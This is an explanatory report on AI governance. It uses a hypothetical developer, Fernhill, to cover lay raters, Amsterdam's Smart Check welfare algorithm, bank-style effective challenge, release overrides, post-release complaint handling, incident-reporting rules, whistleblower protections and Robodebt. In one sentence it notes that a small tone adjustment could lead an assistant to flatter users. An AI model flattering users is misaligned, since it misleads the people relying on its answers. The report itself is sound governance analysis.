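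The differences between groups were real but modest. When raters judged harm to themselves, the probability that a woman would give a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, the largest gap between ethnic groups. It was 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest, which is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. When raters judged harm to others, the probabilities for gender and ethnicity fell to 0.52 and 0.53.

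Raters disagreed a great deal, whatever their group. A standard measure of agreement, which equals 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.24 across all raters. The youngest Black raters agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as they agreed with everyone else. Among East Asian raters aged 44 and over, the ratio was 0.83, so they agreed with outsiders more than with each other. A company that appoints one panel member to represent each group is therefore likely to mistake that person's opinion for the group's.

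Rastogi and colleagues also report that their raters' judgements differed considerably from those of reviewers trained in safety policy. This difference matters more to a company than the gaps between groups, because its second line consists largely of people with such training. However, the sample probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers prioritised images on which earlier reviewers had disagreed.

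The characteristics that matter also vary with the material. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) draws partly on 107,620 comments that people had rated for toxicity. The raters' religious leaning, age and sexuality had the most significant effects on the scores. Fernhill cannot know in advance which characteristics will matter for its people-search feature, which is another reason to recruit people by their exposure to the harm as well as by age or ethnicity.

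There is less evidence on public red-teaming, in which volunteers try to make a system misbehave. The images in the Google study came from one such exercise, the Adversarial Nibbler challenge, whose participants submitted more than 6,000 prompts and images they considered unsafe. Five trained reviewers judged each one, and they did not always agree with the volunteer. A disputed image could be a fault the reviewers failed to recognise or a harmless picture the volunteer disliked. The total also does not show how many of these faults a company's own testers would have found. Finding out would require both groups to test the same model and a comparison of the faults each found.

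Lay rating is at least cheap. The researchers recruited 23 to 25 people for each of the 30 groups and paid each person $22.50. The total was roughly $16,000 for 35,164 judgements, or less than 50 cents a judgement before platform fees and staff time. A large developer could afford this for every major release, even if the benefit turned out to be small.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Before testing an algorithm on people applying for welfare, the city of Amsterdam consulted a council that represented them. The council told the city to stop, but the city went ahead. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published their investigation of the case in June 2025. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the journalists' unusual access. They wrote tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and returned the totals.

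In Amsterdam, a caseworker screens each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the screening, hoping to run fewer investigations and find real errors in a larger share of them. It expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and number of addresses, and left out gender and nationality.

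The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022, after several meetings, the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city to stop. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud. It also thought the use of personal data was disproportionate to the small number of irregularities, and objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control.

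The council said in its letter that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and the arithmetic supports its concern. Caseworkers flagged around 7% of people. If the city investigates that many and 3% commit fraud, at least four in every seven people investigated have not committed fraud, however good the screening is. Some of them will have made honest mistakes worth correcting, but they still have to go through an investigation.

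The developers removed age and other variables that could introduce bias, and took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. They continued the project, and the council withdrew. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said there was "too much emotion in that group" for it ever to have backed the idea.

The first tests went badly. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city corrected this by reweighting the training data, that is, by giving some past cases more influence than others. The correction depended on a choice about what counts as fair, which Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* illustrates with figures for the original model:

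| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants whom the model wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the second measure, which the city chose, and Dutch applicants worse by the third. If the groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, reducing the gap on one measure widens it on another. The choice of measure depends on which kind of unfair treatment does more harm, and people who have been investigated are better placed to judge that than data scientists.

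In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The pilot tested whether the model treated groups equally and whether it was better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed closer review. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals fared worse than others. The number of investigations increased, but the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed.

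The city's account is more favourable: Smart Check appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false alarms, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse published its figures and methods, which makes its version easier to check, but it also relied on totals from the city that officials could not fully reproduce. The sources disagree on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, and without that parallel screening any comparison with the old method is unreliable. Part of the poor performance was probably fixable, since Lighthouse thinks the city set the score for triggering an investigation too low, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

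Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure it would prevent discrimination. The project team had wanted about another year. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, who by its own analysis were biased too and more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

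The Participation Council had warned 20 months earlier that discrimination was a serious risk. It was right, although removing the variables it objected to did not solve the problem. The more useful lesson is that an objection to building a system at all needs to go to someone with the power to cancel it. Data scientists could deal with the objection to using year of birth, but only elected politicians could properly decide whether the whole scheme was proportionate, and the city council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

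### Consultation as cover

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look more legitimate than it is. They also warned that involvement can exploit participants, who give their time and knowledge while the organisation keeps the benefits. In the 2022 version, they distinguish participation as work, such as labelling data, from participation as consultation and participation as justice. A company that counts its paid image raters as "community involvement" confuses the first two.

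Smart Check partly fits the criticism. In its account, the city says citizen participation "played a crucial role" in the development phase, although the citizens had asked it to abandon the project. The city discontinued the Participation Council in 2024. But the consultation did change the model, and it produced a dated, public objection that critics could later cite against the city. A company that consults nobody leaves no such record. Even a consultation with little power can be worth having if the participants are free to publish what they said.

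The stronger reply is to give participants more power, including the power to refuse. Data & Society (2023), a US research institute, counts heeding people's refusal as a form of participation, alongside asking for their insight. Amsterdam's camera vehicle project partly did this. Members of the focus group questioned whether the vehicle should exist, and the project team let them discuss it. The city also required bidders for the AI contract to help gather public input. Participants' concerns led to changes in how long the city keeps data, how the vehicle identifies itself, and when and where it scans.

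That is more influence than the Participation Council had over Smart Check, but the vehicle still went ahead, so the case is good evidence that residents can reshape a system but much weaker evidence that they can stop one. ECNL is not a neutral judge, since it helped write the engagement framework the city was trying out, and it concedes that the process did not remove the imbalance of power between residents and the technical team.

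Few companies will give outsiders a veto over a product, but Fernhill could still let its panel choose some of the questions, publish its advice after launch and send any unanswered objection straight to the board's risk committee. Before the first interview, Fernhill could also write down what feedback would lead it to cancel the people-search feature. If no feedback would, the interviews are product research. They may well improve the feature, but Fernhill should not tell the public that affected people had a say in whether to release it.

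## Challenging and deciding a release

After the interviews and tests, someone at Fernhill has to decide whether the product goes out. Suppose the company has finished a new version of its assistant and wants to give it to every user. Four documents should exist before the launch:

| Step | Author | Document | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Product lead and research lead (first line) | Release assessment | What has changed, which listed risks the change affects, test results beside their limits, objections from affected people |
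| Review | Chief risk officer and evaluators (second line) | Review memo | The evaluators' own results, points of disagreement, and a recommendation to release, release with conditions or wait |
| Decision | Chief executive | Decision record | The choice, the reasons, any conditions, and any recommendation the chief executive rejected |
| Notice | Chief risk officer | Notice to the board's risk committee | The decision record, with the review memo attached in full |

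The first line proposes the limits and the second line agrees to them before anyone runs a test, because a team that has seen a bad result can usually find a reason to call the limit too strict. The chief technology officer could approve small updates if the chief risk officer does not object. The decision on a major release should go to a higher level, because the chief technology officer would otherwise be approving work from their own two departments.

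The chief risk officer sends the notice so that the board reads the second line's own statement of its view rather than a chief executive's summary.

### Effective challenge in banks

The review memo is useful only if it can change the decision. US bank regulators call this kind of review *effective challenge*. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, described it in their April 2011 guidance on statistical models, known as SR 11-7.

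Suppose a bank's statistical model predicts that borrowers will default on 40 of 2,000 loans, but they default on 70. A validator who did not build the model tries to find out whether the economy changed, the data were poor or the developers made a bad assumption. The validator then needs the authority to make the developers fix the model.

In 2011 the regulators held that effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence", according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the old and new guidance. Competence is the skill to find bad assumptions. Incentives are the reasons to look for them, and the 2011 guidance dealt in detail with separate reporting lines and pay. A validator in another department can still lose a bonus if the model is late. Influence means that developers have to act on the criticism,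 so the guidance also covered validators' explicit authority to challenge them.

These requirements transfer well to AI, but one of the validator's best tools, checking predictions against outcomes, does not. A bank can compare predicted defaults with actual ones within a year or two. Fernhill cannot wait to see whether anyone builds a nerve agent with the assistant's help, so its reviewers have to rely on proxy tests. Their skill therefore matters even more than in a bank, because a weak test can make an unsafe model look safe.

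### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued the new text with covering letter SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC with Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still includes effective challenge, which it says requires people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". These three criteria are a good short test for any second line.

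The revised guidance omits much of the detail behind those words. The agencies now write that the quality of a validation depends on the rigour of the review and not on the bank's organisational structure. This is reasonable, since a separate department can still do weak reviews. But an outsider can quickly check reporting lines and bonus rules, whereas judging rigour takes an expert with full access. Neither version of the guidance binds a developer, but one that wants a checklist would do better with the 2011 version.

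The new guidance hardly binds banks either, since it sets no enforceable standards and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe or unsound practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the old threshold was $1 billion, according to Orrick.

It also leaves out generative and agentic AI, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". A US bank that buys Fernhill's model therefore has to work out suitable controls from its general risk practices. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves.

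In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They had not issued it by early December 2026, so banks and developers had no published questions to answer yet. The request is not in OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, or OCC's *2026 News Releases* (2026), which runs to 4 December. A request for comment in September dealt with suppliers and other third parties.

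On 4 November the OCC published a framework for its examiners assessing banks' use of "super intelligence", the US government's new term for what the law calls artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology. A basic program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

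"Internal Audit & Independent Challenge" is one of the framework's sixteen components. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may also want someone with authority to approve or stop a system at important stages, and internal reports that list exceptions to controls. The law firm adds that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements. A US bank using generative AI therefore has a fair idea of what an examiner may ask about, but there is no rule on how much power its second line should have.

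### Advice, veto or escalation

Fernhill has to decide for itself how much power to give its chief risk officer over a release. The weakest option is to let the officer only advise. This keeps responsibility with the people who build and sell the product, and it rarely delays a release. But the chief executive can ignore the advice without consequence, and after this happens a few times the evaluators may stop giving it.

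A veto solves that problem but creates others. Research and product leads may start to treat approval as proof of safety and stop looking for faults themselves. The chief risk officer gets blamed for delays but gets little credit for preventing accidents, so may block too many releases or, under pressure, rarely use the veto. Some releases also reduce risk. If a new version fixes a flaw that leaks stored conversations, blocking it over a smaller problem leaves users worse off, so someone has to weigh the two harms.

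The third option is a right to escalate. The chief executive can still override an objection, but the chief risk officer can take the matter to the board's risk committee, and the release waits until the committee has seen it. A chief executive who has to defend an override to directors will probably override less often. The wait has to be short, perhaps three working days, so the committee must be able to meet within that time. If it meets only once a quarter, either the release will go ahead before the committee sees it, or the chief risk officer will in effect be able to block the release for months.

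For most companies, the right to escalate is the best default. A veto makes sense for a few limits that the board has set in advance on catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, because the chief risk officer then only has to establish whether the model exceeds them.

Fear of losing pay or a job can stop people from using any of these powers. If the chief technology officer influences the chief risk officer's bonus, or the chief executive alone can dismiss the chief risk officer, then the chief risk officer risks their career by holding firm on an objection. The risk committee should approve the appointment, pay and dismissal of the head of the second line, and no evaluator's bonus should depend on a launch date. Some conflict would remain at a company like Fernhill, where staff probably own shares that rise in value when products ship. Paying second-line staff more in cash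 and less in shares would help, though it might make the jobs harder to fill.

### Delay and selective evidence

Managers often object that challenge slows releases, and it can. According to Orrick, SR 11-7 led banks to invest heavily in regular validation cycles, documentation and organisational structures. It also reports that the industry and the OCC thought banks were applying SR 11-7 more prescriptively than the regulators had intended.

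Suppose Fernhill ships 40 updates a year and a full review takes the evaluators ten working days. Fully reviewing every update would take 400 days, but the team has only about 250 working days in a year. If only four updates need the full review and the other 36 need one day each, the total falls to 76 days. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies similarly recommend that banks review more important models more rigorously.

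Second-line staff should sort the updates, because the product team will be tempted to call its own update minor. They should sort by what could go wrong, not by how much code has changed. For example, a small adjustment to the assistant's tone could lead it to flatter users, which was one of the two risks at Fernhill that nobody was managing.

Starting earlier also saves time. Evaluators who agree on the tests and limits while the model is still in training can test a nearly finished version, and will find some faults while there is time to fix them. The US guidance similarly describes effective challenge as continuing from a model's development through to its monitoring in use.

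Under the same guidance, a bank that urgently needs a model may use it before validation is complete. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's weaknesses, tell the people affected by them, and consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. This approach is sensible for an AI release too, provided somebody sets a date for finishing the review, because temporary use can otherwise last for years.

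A more serious objection is that reviewers see only what the first line shows them. Suppose the product team runs a safety test five times with different settings, and a model that is not good enough has a 30% chance of passing each time. The chance of at least one pass is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If the release assessment contains only a run that passed, it will mislead the second line even though it reports that run accurately.

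One remedy is to have the first line register each test before running it and hand over the records of every run, including those it stopped early. This takes little work and deals with selective reporting, but it does not help if the test was too easy. To address that, the evaluators need direct access to the model, their own computing power, and tests they withhold from the builders.

Running every test twice would waste a lot of computing, so Fernhill's evaluators could rerun a random tenth of the first line's tests and focus their own tests on the three or four most serious risks. They should also ask how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous capabilities. Not all companies commit to trying. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared twelve companies' published policies and found that only seven dealt with drawing out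 a model's full capabilities.

### How three developers decide

All twelve policies in METR's comparison described some form of accountability, and all but those of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA set conditions for halting a deployment. Companies first adopted such policies voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and comply with one. A large developer that ignores its published decision procedure may therefore be breaking the law.

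The procedures change quickly. In December 2025 METR listed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and by 8 July 2026 the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. Anyone relying on a clause in any of the three companies' policies should check the version number first.

Management has traditionally made the release decision at Anthropic in ordinary cases. Under version 2.2 of the company's policy, the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made it together. Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 in February as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy now centres on Risk Reports. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, these reports give the company's reasons for continuing development and deployment as well as its test results.

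Version 3.0 also introduced a stronger check for cases where Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the basis of low "marginal risk", meaning that its model adds little to the risk other companies' models already create. The board must then approve the decision, as must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. An extra check is useful here because almost any company in a race can argue that its own contribution is small. Version 3.4 also has rules for outside review of Risk Reports, including how Anthropic selects the reviewers and what access they get.

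OpenAI separates the roles more clearly. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of staff makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee decides. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. The advisory group also approves the *threat models*, which are descriptions of how a model could lead to severe harm. This gives the group influence long before a launch, because the threat models determine what OpenAI tests for.

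Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0 when METR compared the policies), staff prepare a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. If a model has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds, an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. The framework is much vaguer than OpenAI's about who could overrule that body.

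If a board can only reverse a release, rather than having to approve it first, it may act too late, especially if the company has let users download the model. Anthropic's rule for marginal risk is the strictest of the three on this point, though it covers only some decisions. At OpenAI, much depends on whether the board's committee hears of an objection before or after the launch.

All three companies' commitments are weakest on what they publish after an override. Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to disclosing one, since they have to explain why the company went ahead, and GovAI points out that they let Anthropic say industry-wide risk is too high even as it proceeds. OpenAI undertakes to publish test results and safeguards with its major releases, but these might not reveal that the Safety Advisory Group had recommended waiting. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model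 poses a serious risk that it has not reduced, but that would not tell the public about a disagreement among its staff. Fernhill could improve on all three by committing to publish the fact of any override, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker.

### A failed test ten days before launch

The new version of Fernhill's assistant is due out in ten days. One of its limits is that it may mishandle no more than 1% of test conversations with users in acute distress, as judged by clinicians. The product team found 8 mishandled conversations in its test of 1,000 (0.8%). The evaluators then ran 1,000 conversations that the builders had never seen and found 20 (2%).

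The product lead first thinks the evaluators were unlucky, but if the true rate were 1%, they would see 20 or more only about 0.3% of the time. The product lead then suggests combining the two tests, which gives 28 in 2,000, or 1.4%. That is still over the limit, and it makes the model look better than it is, because the builders had trained it on conversations much like those in the first test.

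The current version badly handles 100 of each day's 10,000 conversations with distressed users. A full launch would double that.

The product lead has three options. The first is further training, which would take three weeks and miss the launch date. The second is a detector that recognises distressed users and sends them to the old version. Engineers can set up the detector in four days. The third is to launch to a small share of users. If the product lead thinks the 1% limit is wrong, they should argue that for the next release, not this one.

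The product team says the detector catches 80% of distressed users, which would make the rate 1.2% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 2%), slightly above the limit. The chief risk officer doubts this estimate because the users the detector misses are probably those who express their distress indirectly, and the new version may handle those users worst. If all its bad replies go to these users, the detector prevents none. Nobody has tested this, and the evaluators would need two weeks to do so.

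The chief risk officer can accept the release with conditions, ask for more tests or object, but cannot redesign the product. In this case the chief risk officer recommends waiting three weeks. The chief executive can agree to wait, or override the objection and take responsibility for the result. The risk committee can let an override stand, add conditions or reverse it. The internal auditor, who may have to check the decision later, takes no part in making it.

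The chief executive decides to launch on time to 5% of users, with the detector running, because a large customer's contract starts that day and requires the new version. The 5% includes that customer. It amounts to 500 conversations a day with distressed users, of which the old version would handle five badly. The new arrangement would handle six badly if the detector works as the product team believes, and ten or more if the chief risk officer's worst case is right. This is an override, and it should leave a record like this one:

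| Entry | What Fernhill writes |
|---|---|
| Limit and results | Limit 1%, agreed before testing. Product team 0.8% (8 of 1,000); evaluators 2% (20 of 1,000) |
| Objection, in the chief risk officer's words | "We do not know how the new version treats the people the detector misses. Wait three weeks." |
| Options rejected | Three-week delay; launch to all users with the detector |
| Decision, reason and name | The chief executive, by name, approves a launch to 5% of users because a customer's contract starts that day |
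| Expected harm | One more badly handled conversation a day, or at least five more if the detector fails |
| Condition for stopping | More than 56 badly handled conversations in a week |
| Expiry | After 21 days all users return to the old version, unless the new one has passed the evaluators' test |
| Notice | The risk committee received this record and the full review memo seven days before launch |
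| Publication | The release notes give both test results and state that the chief risk officer advised waiting |

The figure of 56 is halfway between the 42 bad conversations a week that Fernhill would expect if the detector works (6 × 7) and the 70 it would expect if it does not (10 × 7). The detector cannot count the users it misses, so to count bad conversations Fernhill would have to run a slower, more thorough search over each day's conversations and give clinicians the results. If it cannot do that, it cannot know when to stop, and the risk committee would have good reason to reverse the decision.

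The override is defensible, but not obviously right. Over three weeks it exposes perhaps 21 more people to a bad reply, or more than 100 in the chief risk officer's worst case, compared with about 2,100 for a full launch without the detector. Some directors would still refuse to expose 100 more people to meet a contract date. They can refuse only because they have the numbers, the objection and seven days to act.

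## Acting on complaints and reports after release

Rare faults can get through even a careful release review. Suppose Fernhill's new version tells someone on the blood thinner warfarin that ibuprofen is safe for them in one conversation in 10,000, when the combination can cause serious bleeding. If Fernhill runs 5,000 independent test conversations that resemble real use, there is a 61% chance that the fault never appears (0.9999^5,000). After release, at 10 million conversations a day, it would happen about 1,000 times a day.

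Increasing the number of tests to 30,000 lowers the chance of missing the fault to 5%, but testers would still miss a fault one-tenth as common about three times in four, and that fault would affect 100 conversations a day. Testers also have to recognise that the answer is wrong, and someone who knows nothing about warfarin may not.

Some users will notice the problem, but few will report it. If one in 200 affected people reports it, Fernhill gets five such reports a day. Suppose the company receives 4,000 reports a day in total, mostly about prices, slow replies and refusals. An employee who reads 100 of them at random has a 12% chance of seeing at least one about warfarin, and less than a 1% chance of seeing two and suspecting a pattern.

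### Where reports come from

| Channel | Good at finding | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| User reports | Faults that are obvious to the user | Convincing errors, and harm to people who are not users |
| Appeals against decisions | Wrong decisions about individuals, with evidence | People who do not know they can appeal, or lack the time |
| Outside researchers | Security holes and faults that anyone can reproduce | Faults that arise only in private use |
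| Incident databases and news | Serious harm, including at other companies | Harm that nobody publicised |
| Staff concerns | Problems that managers have ignored or hidden | Problems that nobody inside has noticed |

Appeals matter most to organisations that make decisions about people, such as the bank that uses Fernhill's model to summarise loan applications. A florist who appeals against a refusal will send her accounts for February and May, so the bank learns that the summary was misleading and why. Fernhill learns this only if the bank passes it on, so the contract should require that.

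Outside researchers need an address to write to, a promise that the company will not sue them for good-faith testing, and an agreed period for the company to fix problems before they publish. Incident databases are useful because competitors' models often share weaknesses. If another company's assistant has given dangerous advice about warfarin, Fernhill can test its own assistant the same day. A man whom the assistant wrongly calls a fraudster also needs a way to complain, and he may not have an account, so at least one form should work without one.

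### Handling a report

Fernhill's support staff log each report with its date of arrival, the reporter's own words and, with permission, the conversation. Reading all 4,000 at two minutes each would take 133 hours a day, or about 18 people. Software can do the first sort. People then read every report that might involve serious harm, and a random sample of the rest to find what the software missed.

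The sorting should reflect how bad the harm could be, whether it can be undone and whether it is still happening. For example, a pharmacist's polite note about warfarin should rank above a furious message about a price rise. Second-line staff should write the sorting rules, for the same reason that they sort the updates before a release.

The next step is to group similar reports. One user writes "ibuprofen", another "Advil", and a third says only that the assistant's advice about painkillers put her father in hospital. Software that compares meaning rather than exact words can group these reports, and after a week the group would contain about 35. A single credible report of serious harm should go forward without waiting for similar ones.

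Once someone has described the fault, engineers can search stored conversations for it, as far as the company's privacy rules allow. Fernhill would discover through such a search that five reports a day correspond to 1,000 conversations. It could then also warn the people who received the advice.

Each group of reports gets a deadline and one owner in the first line. Here the manager responsible for factual answers has 24 hours to stop the harm, perhaps by having the assistant refer questions about warfarin to a pharmacist, and two weeks to fix the cause. If a recent update introduced the fault, withdrawing it may be the fastest remedy, as OpenAI did with a version of GPT-4o in 2025.

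The second line decides when the matter is closed. Its staff rerun the reported conversations, try reworded versions and watch the incoming reports. If the fault were still producing an average of five reports a day, fewer than 1% of days would have none (e⁻⁵), so a day or two without reports is good evidence that the repair worked. The evidence is much weaker if people have stopped reporting because nobody answered them.

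Fernhill should tell the pharmacist what it changed, so that the pharmacist can say if the assistant still gives the same advice about aspirin. If Fernhill rejects a report, it should give a reason and name someone who can reconsider the decision.

Each of these steps can fail in a way that leaves traces in the records:

| Step | Failure | What the records look like |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | The form requires an account | No reports from non-users |
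| Sort | Software ranks reports by how angry they sound | Serious cases turn up in the low-priority sample, or in the news first |
| Group | Staff treat each report as a one-off | Hundreds of closed reports with the same apology and no entry for a shared cause |
| Assign | Two teams pass the fault back and forth | Several changes of owner and a deadline that keeps moving |
| Track closure | The owner marks the fault as fixed without testing it | Closed entries with no test result, then new reports of the same fault |
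| Reply | Reporters hear nothing | Fewer reports, while random checks find as many faults as before |

The failure to group reports is the hardest to spot because the usual performance figures look excellent. Staff answer and close every report within a day, but the assistant keeps giving the same advice.

### What NIST and the EU Code require

Under MEASURE 3.3 of NIST's framework, organisations should set up processes for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes, and should integrate these processes into how they evaluate the system. Fernhill should make the question about warfarin a test that every later version has to pass.

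NIST's playbook suggests analysing appeals by type, rate and result, and measuring how many people know the feedback channel exists. It also suggests documenting who receives concerns and whether that person has the authority to modify, limit or stop the system. Under Oregon's policy for its own state agencies, *User feedback mechanism* (2026), the owner of an AI use should be able to say of user feedback that "a human will actually see it, and repeated issues will change the system".

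The EU Code of Practice has deadlines. Under Measure 9.1, signatories look for serious incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and make it easy for users and other companies to report them. Measure 9.3 sets the time limit for a first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities:

| Harm that the model led to, directly or indirectly | Days to report |
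|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 |
| Death of a person | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 |

Signatories have more time to report a death than a security breach, probably in part because a breach can still be spreading, whereas it can take days to find out whether a chatbot contributed to a death. They have to report reasonably likely links as well as established ones.

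Measure 9.2 lists what the first report contains, including the dates, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the company's response. The root cause analysis can follow later. According to the copy of the Code published by Zacherl, the company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If a serious incident or near miss undermines the company's original argument that the model was safe enough to release, the company also has to update its report on the model. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems have similar limits of 2, 10 and 15 days and allow an incomplete first report.

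The Code counts the deadline from when the company "becomes aware" of its model's involvement, which leaves a loophole. Suppose a user's daughter writes to Fernhill on 3 March that her father is in hospital with internal bleeding after following the assistant's advice, but nobody there reads her message until 20 March. The deadline is 4 April if Fernhill counts from the day it read the message, but 18 March, already past, if it counts from the day the message arrived. Fernhill should count from arrival, because otherwise a company could gain time by leaving its messages unopened.

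### Protection for staff who report

Employees may know things that no user could report, for example that a manager left failed tests out of a release assessment. If the usual reporting channel leads back to that manager, employees need a separate channel to the board's audit or risk committee or to a regulator, and protection if they use it.

In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It bans retaliation against workers, including contractors, who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true, and it lets them report directly to the authorities. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months. The AI Office has had an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.

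California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers when they report violations of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk broadly means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and brief officers and directors at least quarterly.

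Each law has gaps. An EU worker who believes a model is dangerous but cannot point to a breach of the law has weaker protection under the Directive. In California, the catastrophic threshold would exclude the warfarin fault unless the company had also broken the statute. The statute also doesn't cover a salesperson who happens to find a hidden test result, though other state whistleblower laws may help. Measure 8.3 of the EU Code goes further by discouraging retaliation against anyone who tells the authorities about systemic risks, whether or not the company broke a law, but the Code lists this only as an example of a healthy risk culture. A company can close most of these gaps by promising in its employment contracts to protect any staff member or contractor who reports a safety concern in good faith.

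### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to demand repayments from welfare recipients. Government lawyers had questioned its method before it began. The system used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning, but it is one of the best-documented cases of an automated system that kept running while complaints, appeals and legal advice showed that it was wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, examined why it kept running and made 57 recommendations.

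Robodebt had a simple fault. Australian benefits depend on a person's actual income in each fortnight, but the system took the income an employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and spread it evenly across the period. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights made it appear that she had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she truthfully reported no income. If she did not answer the letter, or could not find payslips from up to five years earlier, the system raised a debt and could add a 10% penalty.

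Officials had previously used such mismatches only to select about 20,000 files a year for manual review. By late 2016 the system was sending out 20,000 letters a week. The Department of Human Services ran it, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind it. The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describe a long series of warnings:

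| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Human Services' own analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the manually calculated amount | Work on the scheme sped up |
| Late 2014 | Social Services' lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging |
| 2015 | About 60% of people in a pilot did not respond | The written briefing on the pilot never went to the head of Human Services |
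| 2016 to January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her supervisor, her directors and finally the head of the department | The head did not engage with them |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Complaints flooded in, and the Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister about averaging | The minister improved the process but kept averaging |
| January 2017 | The acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging | The permanent head halted the request, the commission found |
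| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice said the method was not permissible | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped relying on them alone that November |

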